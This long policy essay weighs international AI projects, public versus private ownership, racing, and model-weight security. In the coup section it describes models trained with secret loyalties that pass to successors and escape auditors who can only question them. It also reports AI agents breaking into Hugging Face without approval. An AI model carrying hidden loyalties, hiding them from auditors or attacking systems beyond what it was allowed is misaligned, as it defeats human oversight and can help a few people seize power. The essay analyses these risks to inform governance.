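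Setting up a joint project would not make AI safe. It would only give the decision to build more powerful AI to better decision-makers, and the members would still need to agree on when to do so. Governments might also never create the project. It would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any one member, so few governments would have much reason to push for it. If the treaty made one country's participation essential, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing to join. Finke treats the project as a necessary condition in MIRI's plan, although MIRI's own wording is only "may include".

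Finke instead recommends limits that would last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing them. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. A deadline makes it easier for a cautious government to sign, but developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last year preparing to race. Governments that wanted a joint project to replace the limits would have to design it well before the deadline.

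Finke and MIRI also disagree about how much notice a departing country should give. Finke suggests four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This makes joining safer, because a member could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up. MIRI requires 12 months, so that the other members have time to make sure the departing country does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

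### Why states might cheat

Supporters of a joint project can reply that, under limits alone, states would give up a potentially enormous advantage and get little in return beyond safety. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence might build it in secret. If it owned part of a joint project, it could lose its share by doing so.

Suppose a government values a successful secret project at 100 and the punishment for being caught at minus 60. If inspectors have an even chance of catching it, cheating is worth 50 − 30 = 20 on average, so the government gains by cheating. If the government also has a stake worth 50 in a joint project, which it forfeits if caught, cheating is worth 50 − 55 = −5, and it does better to comply. But if inspectors catch only one cheat in ten, cheating is worth 90 − 11 = 79 even with the stake, so a shared stake works only alongside good inspection.

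Whether a government would comply also depends on what it believes about superintelligence. If it accepted MIRI's view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, it would not want to build it and would need no further incentive to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a harder case, in which leaders suspect that somebody else is cheating. Those leaders might then weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

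Countries can have a stake in international limits without a joint developer. Belfield's agency would offer chips and help with using AI, and MIRI's proposal would give members access to computing for permitted purposes. But sharing technology can backfire. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A joint AI laboratory would carry a similar risk, because the scientists it trained could take what they had learned home. It could also offer members a share in the most advanced AI, which is a stronger incentive than chips or medical tools, but MIRI does not want anyone to build such AI yet.

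## Would public ownership bring accountability or concentrate power?

Much of the case for putting a state or a treaty body in charge of advanced AI rests on accountability, since voters can remove a government but not OpenAI's board. But a government already has an army, a police force and the right to keep secrets. If it also owned the most capable AI, people might have less control over the technology than they do now.

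### How people can call a developer to account

The table compares eight channels under four arrangements. A secret government project here means one whose work the government classifies.

| Channel | Private firm | Public shareholding | Secret government project | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters choose the lawmakers who regulate it | Voters also choose the leaders who appoint the state's representatives | Voters choose the leader in charge, but cannot judge work they cannot see | Each country's voters choose one member government among several |
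| Legislature | Can summon executives and change the law | Can also change the terms of the shareholding | Controls the budget, though few members may know what it pays for | Each parliament can question only its own government |
| Courts | Regulators and injured people can sue | The same, but a government that sues may reduce the value of its own shares | Secrecy and legal immunity block many claims | Usually immune from national courts |
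| Public records | Filings for investors, if it is listed | The same, plus the state's votes if the law requires it to publish them | Almost none for decades | Whatever the members agree to publish |
| Shareholders | Can vote, though founders may outvote them | The state votes alongside them | None | Member states, under their voting rule |
| Press | Staff who talk risk their jobs and a lawsuit | The same | Staff who talk risk prison | Depends on the members' secrecy laws |
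| Staff who leave | Can join a rival or start one | The same | Can seldom continue the work elsewhere | Have no rival to join if the project is exclusive |
| Customers who leave | Can switch to a rival | The same | There may be no customers | Have no rival to switch to if the project is exclusive |

Secrecy may affect accountability more than ownership does. When the state holds shares in an AI company, almost all the ways of holding a private firm to account still apply, and the state can also vote as a shareholder. A secret government project answers directly to an elected leader, but most of the other ways of holding it to account are lost.

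Private companies can be easier to hold accountable in court than governments. California sued OpenAI four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The US government exploded about 100 nuclear bombs above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, and nearly 1,200 people who had lived downwind later sued it. A judge found the government liable for some of their cancers in 1984, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 1987 because the law that lets people sue the federal government exempts decisions that involve policy judgement. Congress offered compensation in 1990, 39 years after the first Nevada test.

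A treaty body can be even harder to sue. United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN has legal immunity.

Elections and legislatures can also fail to hold a government accountable when few people know what it is doing. The National Security Agency spent years collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with a secret court's approval. In March 2013 a senator publicly asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir". Congress ended the programme in 2015, but only after newspapers had revealed it in June 2013 using documents that the contractor Edward Snowden had leaked illegally.

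Staff can restrain an employer if they have somewhere else to go. OpenAI's researchers could force the board to take back Sam Altman because Microsoft had offered to hire them. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience, and the project continued after he left.

### What ownership does to a manager's incentives

Ownership also affects how carefully managers work when nobody is checking. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself rather than pay a private company to do so. A prison contract, their main example, can fix the number of meals, but it can hardly specify every situation in which a guard may use force. The owner holds the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves out.

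In the model, a manager can put effort e into finding cheaper ways of working, which save c(e) but reduce quality by b(e). The manager can also put effort i into improving quality, which brings a benefit of β(i) after any extra running costs. No contract covers either change, and each unit of effort costs the manager 1.

A private owner can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving. To be paid for an improvement, the owner has to bargain with the government, and the two split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change. The government can also replace the manager and still use some of the manager's ideas, so the manager can bargain only over the fraction of the gain, λ, that would be lost if the manager were replaced. The manager receives half of that fraction.

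Managers increase their effort until the benefit to them of one more unit equals its cost. In the conditions below, c′(e) is the saving from one more unit of cost-cutting effort, b′(e) is the resulting loss of quality, and β′(i) is the gain from one more unit of effort on quality.

| | Effort to cut costs | Effort to improve quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
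| Private ownership | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public ownership | (λ/2) × [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2) × β′(i) = 1 |

The private owner cuts costs too far because they do not take the lost quality, b′(e), into account. The public manager does, but gains little from any change, and so does too little to cut costs or improve quality. The private owner also does too little to improve quality, though more than the public manager unless λ is 1. Costs are therefore always lower under private ownership, while quality may be higher or lower.

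Hart and colleagues note that regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract, so the model can also describe a private AI developer under safety rules. Suppose the uncontracted quality is safety and all amounts are in millions of dollars. Effort e on cutting costs saves 20√e but reduces the value of safety by e. Effort i on safety research produces safety worth 16√i, and λ is 0.5.

The private owner keeps cutting costs until another $1 million of effort saves only $1 million, at e = 100. The public manager receives a quarter of the net gain and stops at e = 4.

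| $ million | Best for society | Private ownership | Public ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort to cut costs | 25 | 100 | 4 |
| Costs saved | 100 | 200 | 40 |
| Safety lost | 25 | 100 | 4 |
| Effort to improve safety | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Safety gained | 128 | 64 | 32 |
| Net benefit | 114 | 48 | 60 |

Public ownership scores 12 higher here, although the private firm does four times as much safety research. But changing one assumption can reverse the result. If safety research were 50% more productive (24√i), private ownership would score 108 and public ownership 95. Private ownership would also score higher, by 98 to about 65, if a safety rule that cost nothing to follow or enforce halved the damage from cutting costs. In this model, public ownership is therefore better only where shortcuts are dangerous and rules can't control them.

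The prison evidence available in 1997 was thin, but some of it fits the model. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper. Over 15 months, one in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, though the prisons may have counted injuries differently. At a privately run immigration detention centre in New Jersey, guards fled from a riot in 1995 and called the police from a pay phone. The company had skimped on staffing, partly by breaking its contract, and the government had not done all it could to enforce the contract. A safety rule for AI would have the same weakness if regulators did not enforce it.

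Hart and colleagues favour private companies for designing weapons but not for controlling them. They favour private design because a government can test a weapon against written requirements and because good ideas for new weapons are valuable. But a private owner of nuclear weapons could demand a huge payment in an emergency. A government can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might have to wait for a private owner to break the contract before it could act. An AI model is more like a weapon design if tests can measure its safety. One that could defeat another country's defences by itself would be more like a nuclear weapon, and their argument for public control would be much stronger.

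### What the model leaves out

The basic model has one supplier and one customer. When customers can judge quality and choose among competing suppliers, private owners have the right incentives without state intervention. Competition should therefore give people good chatbots, but it does less for safety, because the victims of an accident may not be the developer's customers.

The model also assumes that public managers are easier to replace than private ones. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead attributes public managers' weak incentives to their lack of control and to the government's greater willingness to cover their losses. Which explanation is right matters for AI because top researchers are very hard to replace. If they were irreplaceable, λ would be 1 and public ownership in the example would produce about 92 instead of 60. But if incentives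 are weak because the government covers losses, hiring irreplaceable people will not strengthen them.

More seriously, the basic model assumes a government that wants what is best for society. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways. A corrupt politician may privatise too much, because a private owner can afford a larger bribe than a public manager with no job security. A politician who rewards supporters with jobs may keep too much under public ownership. Neither politician uses the service itself to hold on to power, which would be difficult with a prison but may be possible with advanced AI.

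A small risk of this kind could outweigh everything else in the example. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of misuse causing $1.2 billion of damage would cancel out public ownership's $12 million advantage. If company executives are more likely to be the abusers, the same calculation favours public ownership.

### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a leader could be freed from that dependence by AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as planning, designing weapons and breaking into computer systems.

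One way to concentrate power is to replace people, such as soldiers, with AI systems that obey a single person. This could happen without anyone planning it. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that is in a hurry to deploy robots and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

The head of a developer could also order its AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which the armed forces might eventually buy. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

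A third danger is that a few people keep the best AI for themselves. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within four months of AI fully taking over AI research. At that speed, anyone a few months ahead could leave everyone else far behind.

Private ownership carries these dangers too, but in different forms. A chief executive has no army and would have to hide any plan to take one over, whereas a head of state already commands the armed forces and could openly introduce obedient AI as a way to make the government more efficient. Public ownership also would not remove the threat from the person running the laboratory. In one scenario, the head of a centralised American project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build secret loyalty into military robots, which later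 surround the White House.

Putting all development in one project would make each of these dangers worse. No rival would have the expertise to audit its models, and the armed forces would have no independently built AI to check them against. The project would also have little commercial reason to let outsiders use its best models. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that a single project could adopt safeguards, but its leaders could reverse them. Competing developers would be a more durable check, because no project leader could abolish them by changing policy. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would be harmful on balance, though it calls this very uncertain.

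Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place before AI can help much with a coup:

- Developers train models to obey the law and to refuse to create secret loyalties.
- Independent auditors examine the models' inner workings, training data and code.
- Security measures restrict even the most senior executives.
- Governments buy military AI from several developers, and nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup.
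- Legislators from all major parties learn what the most advanced systems can do.

If a government centralises development anyway, some opponents of centralisation would prefer a public-private partnership to nationalisation. They would have courts, legislative committees and ideally allied governments oversee the partnership, and would allow several companies to sell access to its models.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. That is plausible, but the safeguards help least against a head of state who sets out to gain control and can invoke a national emergency.

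### Two vetoes or one

Bostrom argues that his model of private companies under public rules gives both the company and the host government a veto, whereas a state project needs only the government's approval.

Suppose a government and a company would each independently approve 30% of proposed harmful uses. If both had to approve, only 9% would go ahead. The extra veto would also block some beneficial uses. If each would independently approve 90% of those, 19% would be rejected.

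This calculation assumes that the government can only use one particular company. If three companies each decided independently, at least one would agree to about 66% of harmful uses, and about 20% would pass overall. The Pentagon had another company to turn to in 2026, when Anthropic refused its terms and OpenAI did not. Competition therefore weakens a company's veto over the government, even though it makes it harder for anyone to monopolise the best AI.

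A veto also fails when the person who holds it doesn't know what is happening. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anybody's approval, and a chief executive who planted secret loyalties in an AI model would be unlikely to ask for permission. The second veto works best when a government openly asks a company for something dangerous. A public owner could preserve part of this protection by leaving private owners a large share of the votes, as Sanders's bill does.

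### Could Sanders's commission stay independent?

Under Sanders's bill, a commission would cast the public's votes. Its independence depends on limits to the president's power to dismiss its members, and the Supreme Court undermined such limits eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill.

The bill takes its wording on dismissal from a 1914 law covering the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. That law let the president dismiss FTC members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. In March 2025 Trump dismissed an FTC member, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of the three. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that she was told only that her continued service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities.

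On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled six to three for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld such protections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss officers who exercise it. It held that an agency exercises this power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", for instance by issuing regulations, judging cases or suing companies. The three dissenting justices predicted "chaos" over the many questions the ruling left open.

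The ruling formally covers only the FTC, so Sanders's commission could argue that it falls outside the ruling. The Senate bill does not let the commission issue regulations, judge disputes or sue anyone. It would vote shares, as any investor does, but companies would have had to surrender those shares by law, and the commission would use them to pursue goals set by Congress, even at the companies' expense. That looks a lot like carrying out a mandate against private parties. The bill also places the commission inside the Treasury, an executive department.

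On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both opinions, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A new commission would have no such tradition, so a president could probably dismiss its members at will.

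The president could then gain control of half the votes at every large American AI company. The American Action Forum fears that suppliers would compete for the best relationship with the White House instead of making the best product. It also thinks private directors might change their votes for fear of government retaliation. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competing companies, but this ban would be hard to enforce when all the state's directors have the same goals.

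Congress would still have a say in replacements. But the president could dismiss the members from other parties, and the rest could carry on without them because the bill sets no quorum.

Congress could require five of the seven votes for any decision. Because at most four commissioners may belong to one party, even a party with four seats would need at least one vote from outside it. This would usefully restrain an ordinary regulator, since a deadlocked agency cannot issue new rules. But if the commission is a shareholder, a deadlock would leave the public's half of the votes unused and the company's other owners or existing directors in charge. A president who wanted to help those owners would only have to dismiss enough commissioners to cause a deadlock.

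Some of the bill's other protections do not depend on job security. The commission would have to publish its votes every three months, so people could see what a president's appointees had done, though mostly after the event. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, or work for one for five years after leaving.

The ruling also makes it harder to keep regulators of private companies independent. A president who controlled a regulator still would not choose a private company's directors, but under Sanders's bill the president could influence both the regulator and half the shareholder votes.

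Davidson and colleagues suggest that the legislature might have to approve dismissals from a centralised project's top positions, but the law would make this safeguard difficult too. The Supreme Court struck down a similar rule for postmasters in 1926, and its reasoning in the Slaughter case makes an exception for the head of an AI project unlikely.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

After the Second World War, the United States put nuclear technology under a public body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories in January 1947. The commission had five civilian members, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw it. From 1954 companies could own nuclear reactors, and the commission had to promote the industry as well as regulate it.

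The commission did not need to make a profit, but it badly wanted its programmes to succeed. In 1947 one of its officials wrote that it should release no document about experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The memo stayed secret until the 1990s.

In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers doubted there was enough evidence that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission withheld their report and let construction begin. Trade unions sued, but the Supreme Court sided with the commission in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without serious harm to the public.

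Elected politicians were slow to correct this, partly because the joint committee itself enthusiastically promoted nuclear power. In 1974, after the commission had combined the two roles for 20 years, Congress abolished it, gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved research and weapons to another agency.

Later events suggest that combining the roles did more harm than public ownership did. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority runs several nuclear power stations under the new regulator, which has fined it. The weapons factories remained secret and largely regulated themselves. In 1989 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, over environmental crimes, and the private contractor that ran it pleaded guilty in 1992. A publicly owned AI developer would therefore need a regulator outside the organisation that owned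 it, with staff who could enter the developer's secret facilities.

### What would settle the question

The danger of a government project depends largely on whether outsiders can detect hidden loyalties in its AI models. Researchers could test this by planting such loyalties in advanced models and giving auditors only the access that a classified project would allow. If the auditors usually found them, a government project would be less dangerous than Davidson and colleagues fear. If the auditors found them only with full access to training data and code, a law creating such a project would have to guarantee that access.

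The choice also depends on how much of safety a regulator can specify. If tests before and during development reliably predicted accidents, public rules could control most dangerous shortcuts, and the Hart model would favour private firms. It would favour public ownership more if testers kept failing to predict serious failures, as long as the government itself could be trusted.

A court case about a public body that only manages investments could show whether Congress can protect a commission like Sanders's from presidential control. If Congress can't, a public shareholding would probably either have to be non-voting or give each new president control of half the shareholder votes in the AI industry.

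It is hard to know whether political leaders or company executives are more likely to abuse advanced AI. Past coups are weak evidence about leaders who would no longer need soldiers, and no company has yet had that kind of power. The number of developers close to the frontier is easy to observe. While several remain within months of one another, each can help expose and resist abuse by the others, whoever owns them. If one pulled far ahead, who owned it would matter much more.

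## Would one project be safer than several?

Several developers can expose one another's abuses of power, but competition may also rush them into accidents. People who want to merge them hope that a single project could spend more time on safety and would have only one set of model weights to protect. Critics answer that a merger would replace a race between companies with a more hostile race between states.

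### A model of a race

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level determines this probability, because the other teams' AIs never run.

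A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. When µ is large, teams differ so much in ability that cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = µ/(e × n). The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n.

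If two teams with µ and e both equal to 1 started at a safety level of 0.8, either could cut its own level by 0.01 for a gain of 0.008 and a loss of 0.005. Both would keep cutting until they reached 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the risk of disaster is 50%. The table applies the formulas to more cases, all with µ at 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
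|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that learns it is weak takes bigger risks to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can only be as careful as its lead over the second team allows.

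More teams usually mean more danger, except when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. A larger field then makes it more likely that the winner is capable enough to win without taking risks. With the importance of ability (µ) at 5 and the enmity between teams (e) at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

When no team has any information, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two states with an enmity of 1. A government that merged its companies could therefore lose the whole benefit if the remaining teams became hostile enough to each other. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers, but also building trust and sharing technology, which reduce enmity directly.

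These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything, and it includes no regulator who could set a minimum safety level for every team.

### Racing at home and with China

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought ask what would change if the West, by which they mostly mean the United States, had only one AGI project. A single project would have no domestic competitor, although teams inside it might still race each other. But regulation could also reduce racing between companies, so they compare a single project with several regulated ones, which makes the gain from merging look smaller.

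Competition can improve safety too. Companies have a reason to look for faults in rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. The signs that this is happening are mixed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and moves Meta up from sixth place to fourth. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Of those three, a merger of American companies would put only xAI under new management.

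One reader of the Forethought essay compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn where some balls are AI systems that will not act as people intend. The reader thinks a single bad draw could be catastrophic, because destroying humanity is easier than defending it, and so the world should draw as seldom as possible. If each project had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster from five projects would be about 23%.

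Davidson replied that one good developer might make the others safer by finding a reliable way to align AI and sharing it, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI systems seek power. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to competitors, and had seen little sign of it so far. Davidson later wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. This favours some consolidation of the American industry, but not a complete merger.

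The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling every American company's computing power might extend the American lead, which would let the United States pause for longer to test a dangerous system. But China could respond by pooling its own resources, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to slow American work. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and pooling adds four months. If a Chinese merger then cuts the lead by three months and American bureaucracy cuts it by another two, the lead shrinks to seven months.

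Even a longer lead might not make the project more cautious. A government that had set it up to beat China would find it politically hard to announce a pause, however far ahead it was.

Xavier O'Rourke, in a comment on the Forethought essay, doubted that pooling would speed up the work. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and faulty training runs, and O'Rourke expected a single project to make worse decisions than the best of several competitors. Hadshar tentatively agreed. Another reader thought a slower project would be an advantage because it would leave more time for safety research. The reply was that bureaucracy slows everything and would make the project worse at safety research too.

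One of the two authors also thought the case for merging American and Chinese development was probably stronger than the case for merging American companies. American regulators can restrain racing between American companies, but no regulator has authority over both countries. A merger with China would do little for security, though, because the partners could take home what they learned.

### The Manhattan trap

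Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a national race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions made by people such as Aschenbrenner who want the United States to get there first: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed country, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

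If both are true, China and Russia have good reason to stop an American project before it succeeds. They might attack its data centres with computer viruses or conventional missiles, hoping the United States would not answer a limited attack with nuclear war. Better security would not solve the problem, because if China could not keep pace by stealing the project's results, it would have more reason to attack.

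Katzke and Futerman see three possible escapes and reject them all:

- China might not realise what is at stake. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no race to win.
- The United States might hide its progress. But other countries can observe huge data centres, their power use and the movements of researchers.
- China might expect to win the race itself. But then the race would be close, and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

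They add that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, since slower improvement would let rivals catch up or intervene. Such a pace would also leave researchers the least time to learn how to control the system. If the researchers succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens.

Some evidence for this comes from war games about AI, in which players who were falling behind regularly resorted to military conflict. This is suggestive, but players in a game do not face the consequences of a real war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on the same argument, warns that racing would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

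The history of the atomic bomb offers some support for this too. The United States built the bomb for fear of a German one, but Germany had decided against a comparable effort in 1942. The American project's secrecy also helped to alert the Soviet Union. That same year, the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that their work had become secret, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet programme.

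Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). On these figures, a country needs only modest trust in its rival to hold back, because holding back is worth more whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

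But the result depends on the value a government assigns to racing alone. If it believed that it could control superintelligence and valued sole possession at 12 instead of 2, it would do better to race whatever its rival did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which supporters of a national project usually have in mind. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government doesn't. If it fears both outcomes equally, it will go ahead. An agreement would have to convince it that the chance of China building superintelligence had fallen below 10%.

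In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, also use a mathematical model to explore why self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The trap is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner's case for a national project, because competing for superintelligence is more dangerous the more decisive the advantage it would give. The objection has less force against a government project with modest aims. The trap could also arise with private developers, since China could fear a private American superintelligence just as much. But Hadshar and Davidson think that if the US government visibly put all its resources into AGI, China would race and spy much harder than if private companies had reached the same capabilities.

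### Guarding weights and ideas

Security is one of the more concrete arguments for a single project. A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and can use it without restrictions. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. It interviewed 32 experts in security and AI about how developers could prevent such thefts.

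RAND's study identified 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five levels of protection, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal gangs and many disloyal employees, and level 5 is for developers that a powerful state has made a top target. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3.

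*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post on a security blog, puts them at roughly level 3, which would still leave them vulnerable to attack by a determined state. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The episode shows that a company's security also depends on its suppliers, although using a model is not the same as stealing its weights.

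A reader of the Forethought essay argued that several developers are only as secure as the weakest of them. If thieves had a 50% chance of stealing from one big project and a 33% chance of stealing from each of three smaller ones, they would have a 70% chance of succeeding against at least one of the three. One of the essay's authors replied that what matters is whether each developer is secure enough, and expected that the US government could bring two to five of them to security level 4 and perhaps level 5.

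A merged project could also have more employees than the companies it replaced. If three companies with 100 employees each became a national project with 1,000, spies would have more people to approach. China would also try harder, and probably sooner, to break into a project that the US government had declared vital. Forethought concludes that a merger would do more to stop criminals and smaller states from stealing model weights than to stop China.

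Attackers can also steal the techniques that developers use to make AI better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to cover them. These techniques keep reducing the compute a developer needs, so a stolen one can substitute for a great deal of hardware. A developer can lock weights in a few servers, but techniques also exist in documents, messages and people's heads. The experts in the study thought even attackers with few resources could often obtain them through human contacts or careless staff.

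The main defence is compartmentalisation, or giving each person only the information they need. At the two highest levels, a developer would also need shielded buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, possibly with help from the security agencies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such measures would change researchers' daily work. They also remove part of the benefit of a merger, since a project that had brought all the best researchers together would have to stop many of them talking to one another.

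The Manhattan Project is evidence for both sides. The army vetted the project's staff and censored their letters, and Germany and Japan learned almost nothing useful. But at least two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, spied for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall each passed on details of the plutonium bomb without knowing about the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design, and historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

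So a single secret project hid the bomb from almost everyone, but not from the Soviet Union, which would be America's main rival after the war. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, had resisted strict compartmentalisation because scientists solved problems faster when they could discuss them, but this openness also helped the spies. Fuchs had arrived with the British team, and the Americans had relied on Britain to vet him. A joint international AI project would have to rely on its partners in the same way, and it would have more partners and more to steal.

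Keeping a model offline might protect its weights better than merging the companies would. According to SecurityWeek, RAND doubted that current methods could secure future models that have to interact with the internet. A government could isolate one dangerous model in a guarded building and leave the companies separate. But then the public couldn't use the model, and its developer would lose the revenue from selling it.

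### One shareholder in every company

A government can reduce competition between AI companies by owning shares in all of them, without merging them. Economists call this common ownership. Suppose a company could release a model two months early and earn an extra $1 billion, $800 million of it at a rival's expense. An investor who owns only that company wants the early release. A public fund that owns half of both companies would gain only $100 million, half of the remaining $200 million, and it might easily decide that two more months of testing are worth more than that.

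In the race model, common ownership has the same effect as reducing enmity. If the state's votes made each of two companies regard its rival's success as 40% as good as its own, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.6, and the risk in the two-team example would fall from 50% to 17%. The 50% stakes in Sanders's bill could have a similar effect, but OpenAI's reported offer of 5% would have a much smaller one.

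Critics say the same effect could harm customers by raising prices and slowing improvements. The best-known evidence concerns investment funds that own shares in competing American airlines. The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that such ownership raised fares by 3 to 7%, but later researchers disputed their method and found no effect. AI companies might respond differently to a state that appoints directors than airlines do to a fund manager.

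The goals that Sanders's bill sets for the state's directors include fair competition and public safety, which would conflict over whether to release a system early. The directors might also discourage one company from exposing another's faults, because the public fund would lose money on the company exposed. Common ownership in the United States would not slow a Chinese developer, though foreign shareholdings of the kind Bostrom proposes would at least address the race between countries.

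### What a single project would need

Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they could easily be wrong. They could be wrong if a government can secure one project but not several, if regulation fails to restrain the companies, or if China lacks the chips to respond. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks it is much higher would give more weight to reducing racing.

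They think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One compromise would be a central project that only trained the basic models and tested their safety. It would then share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Another would keep the developers separate but require them to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

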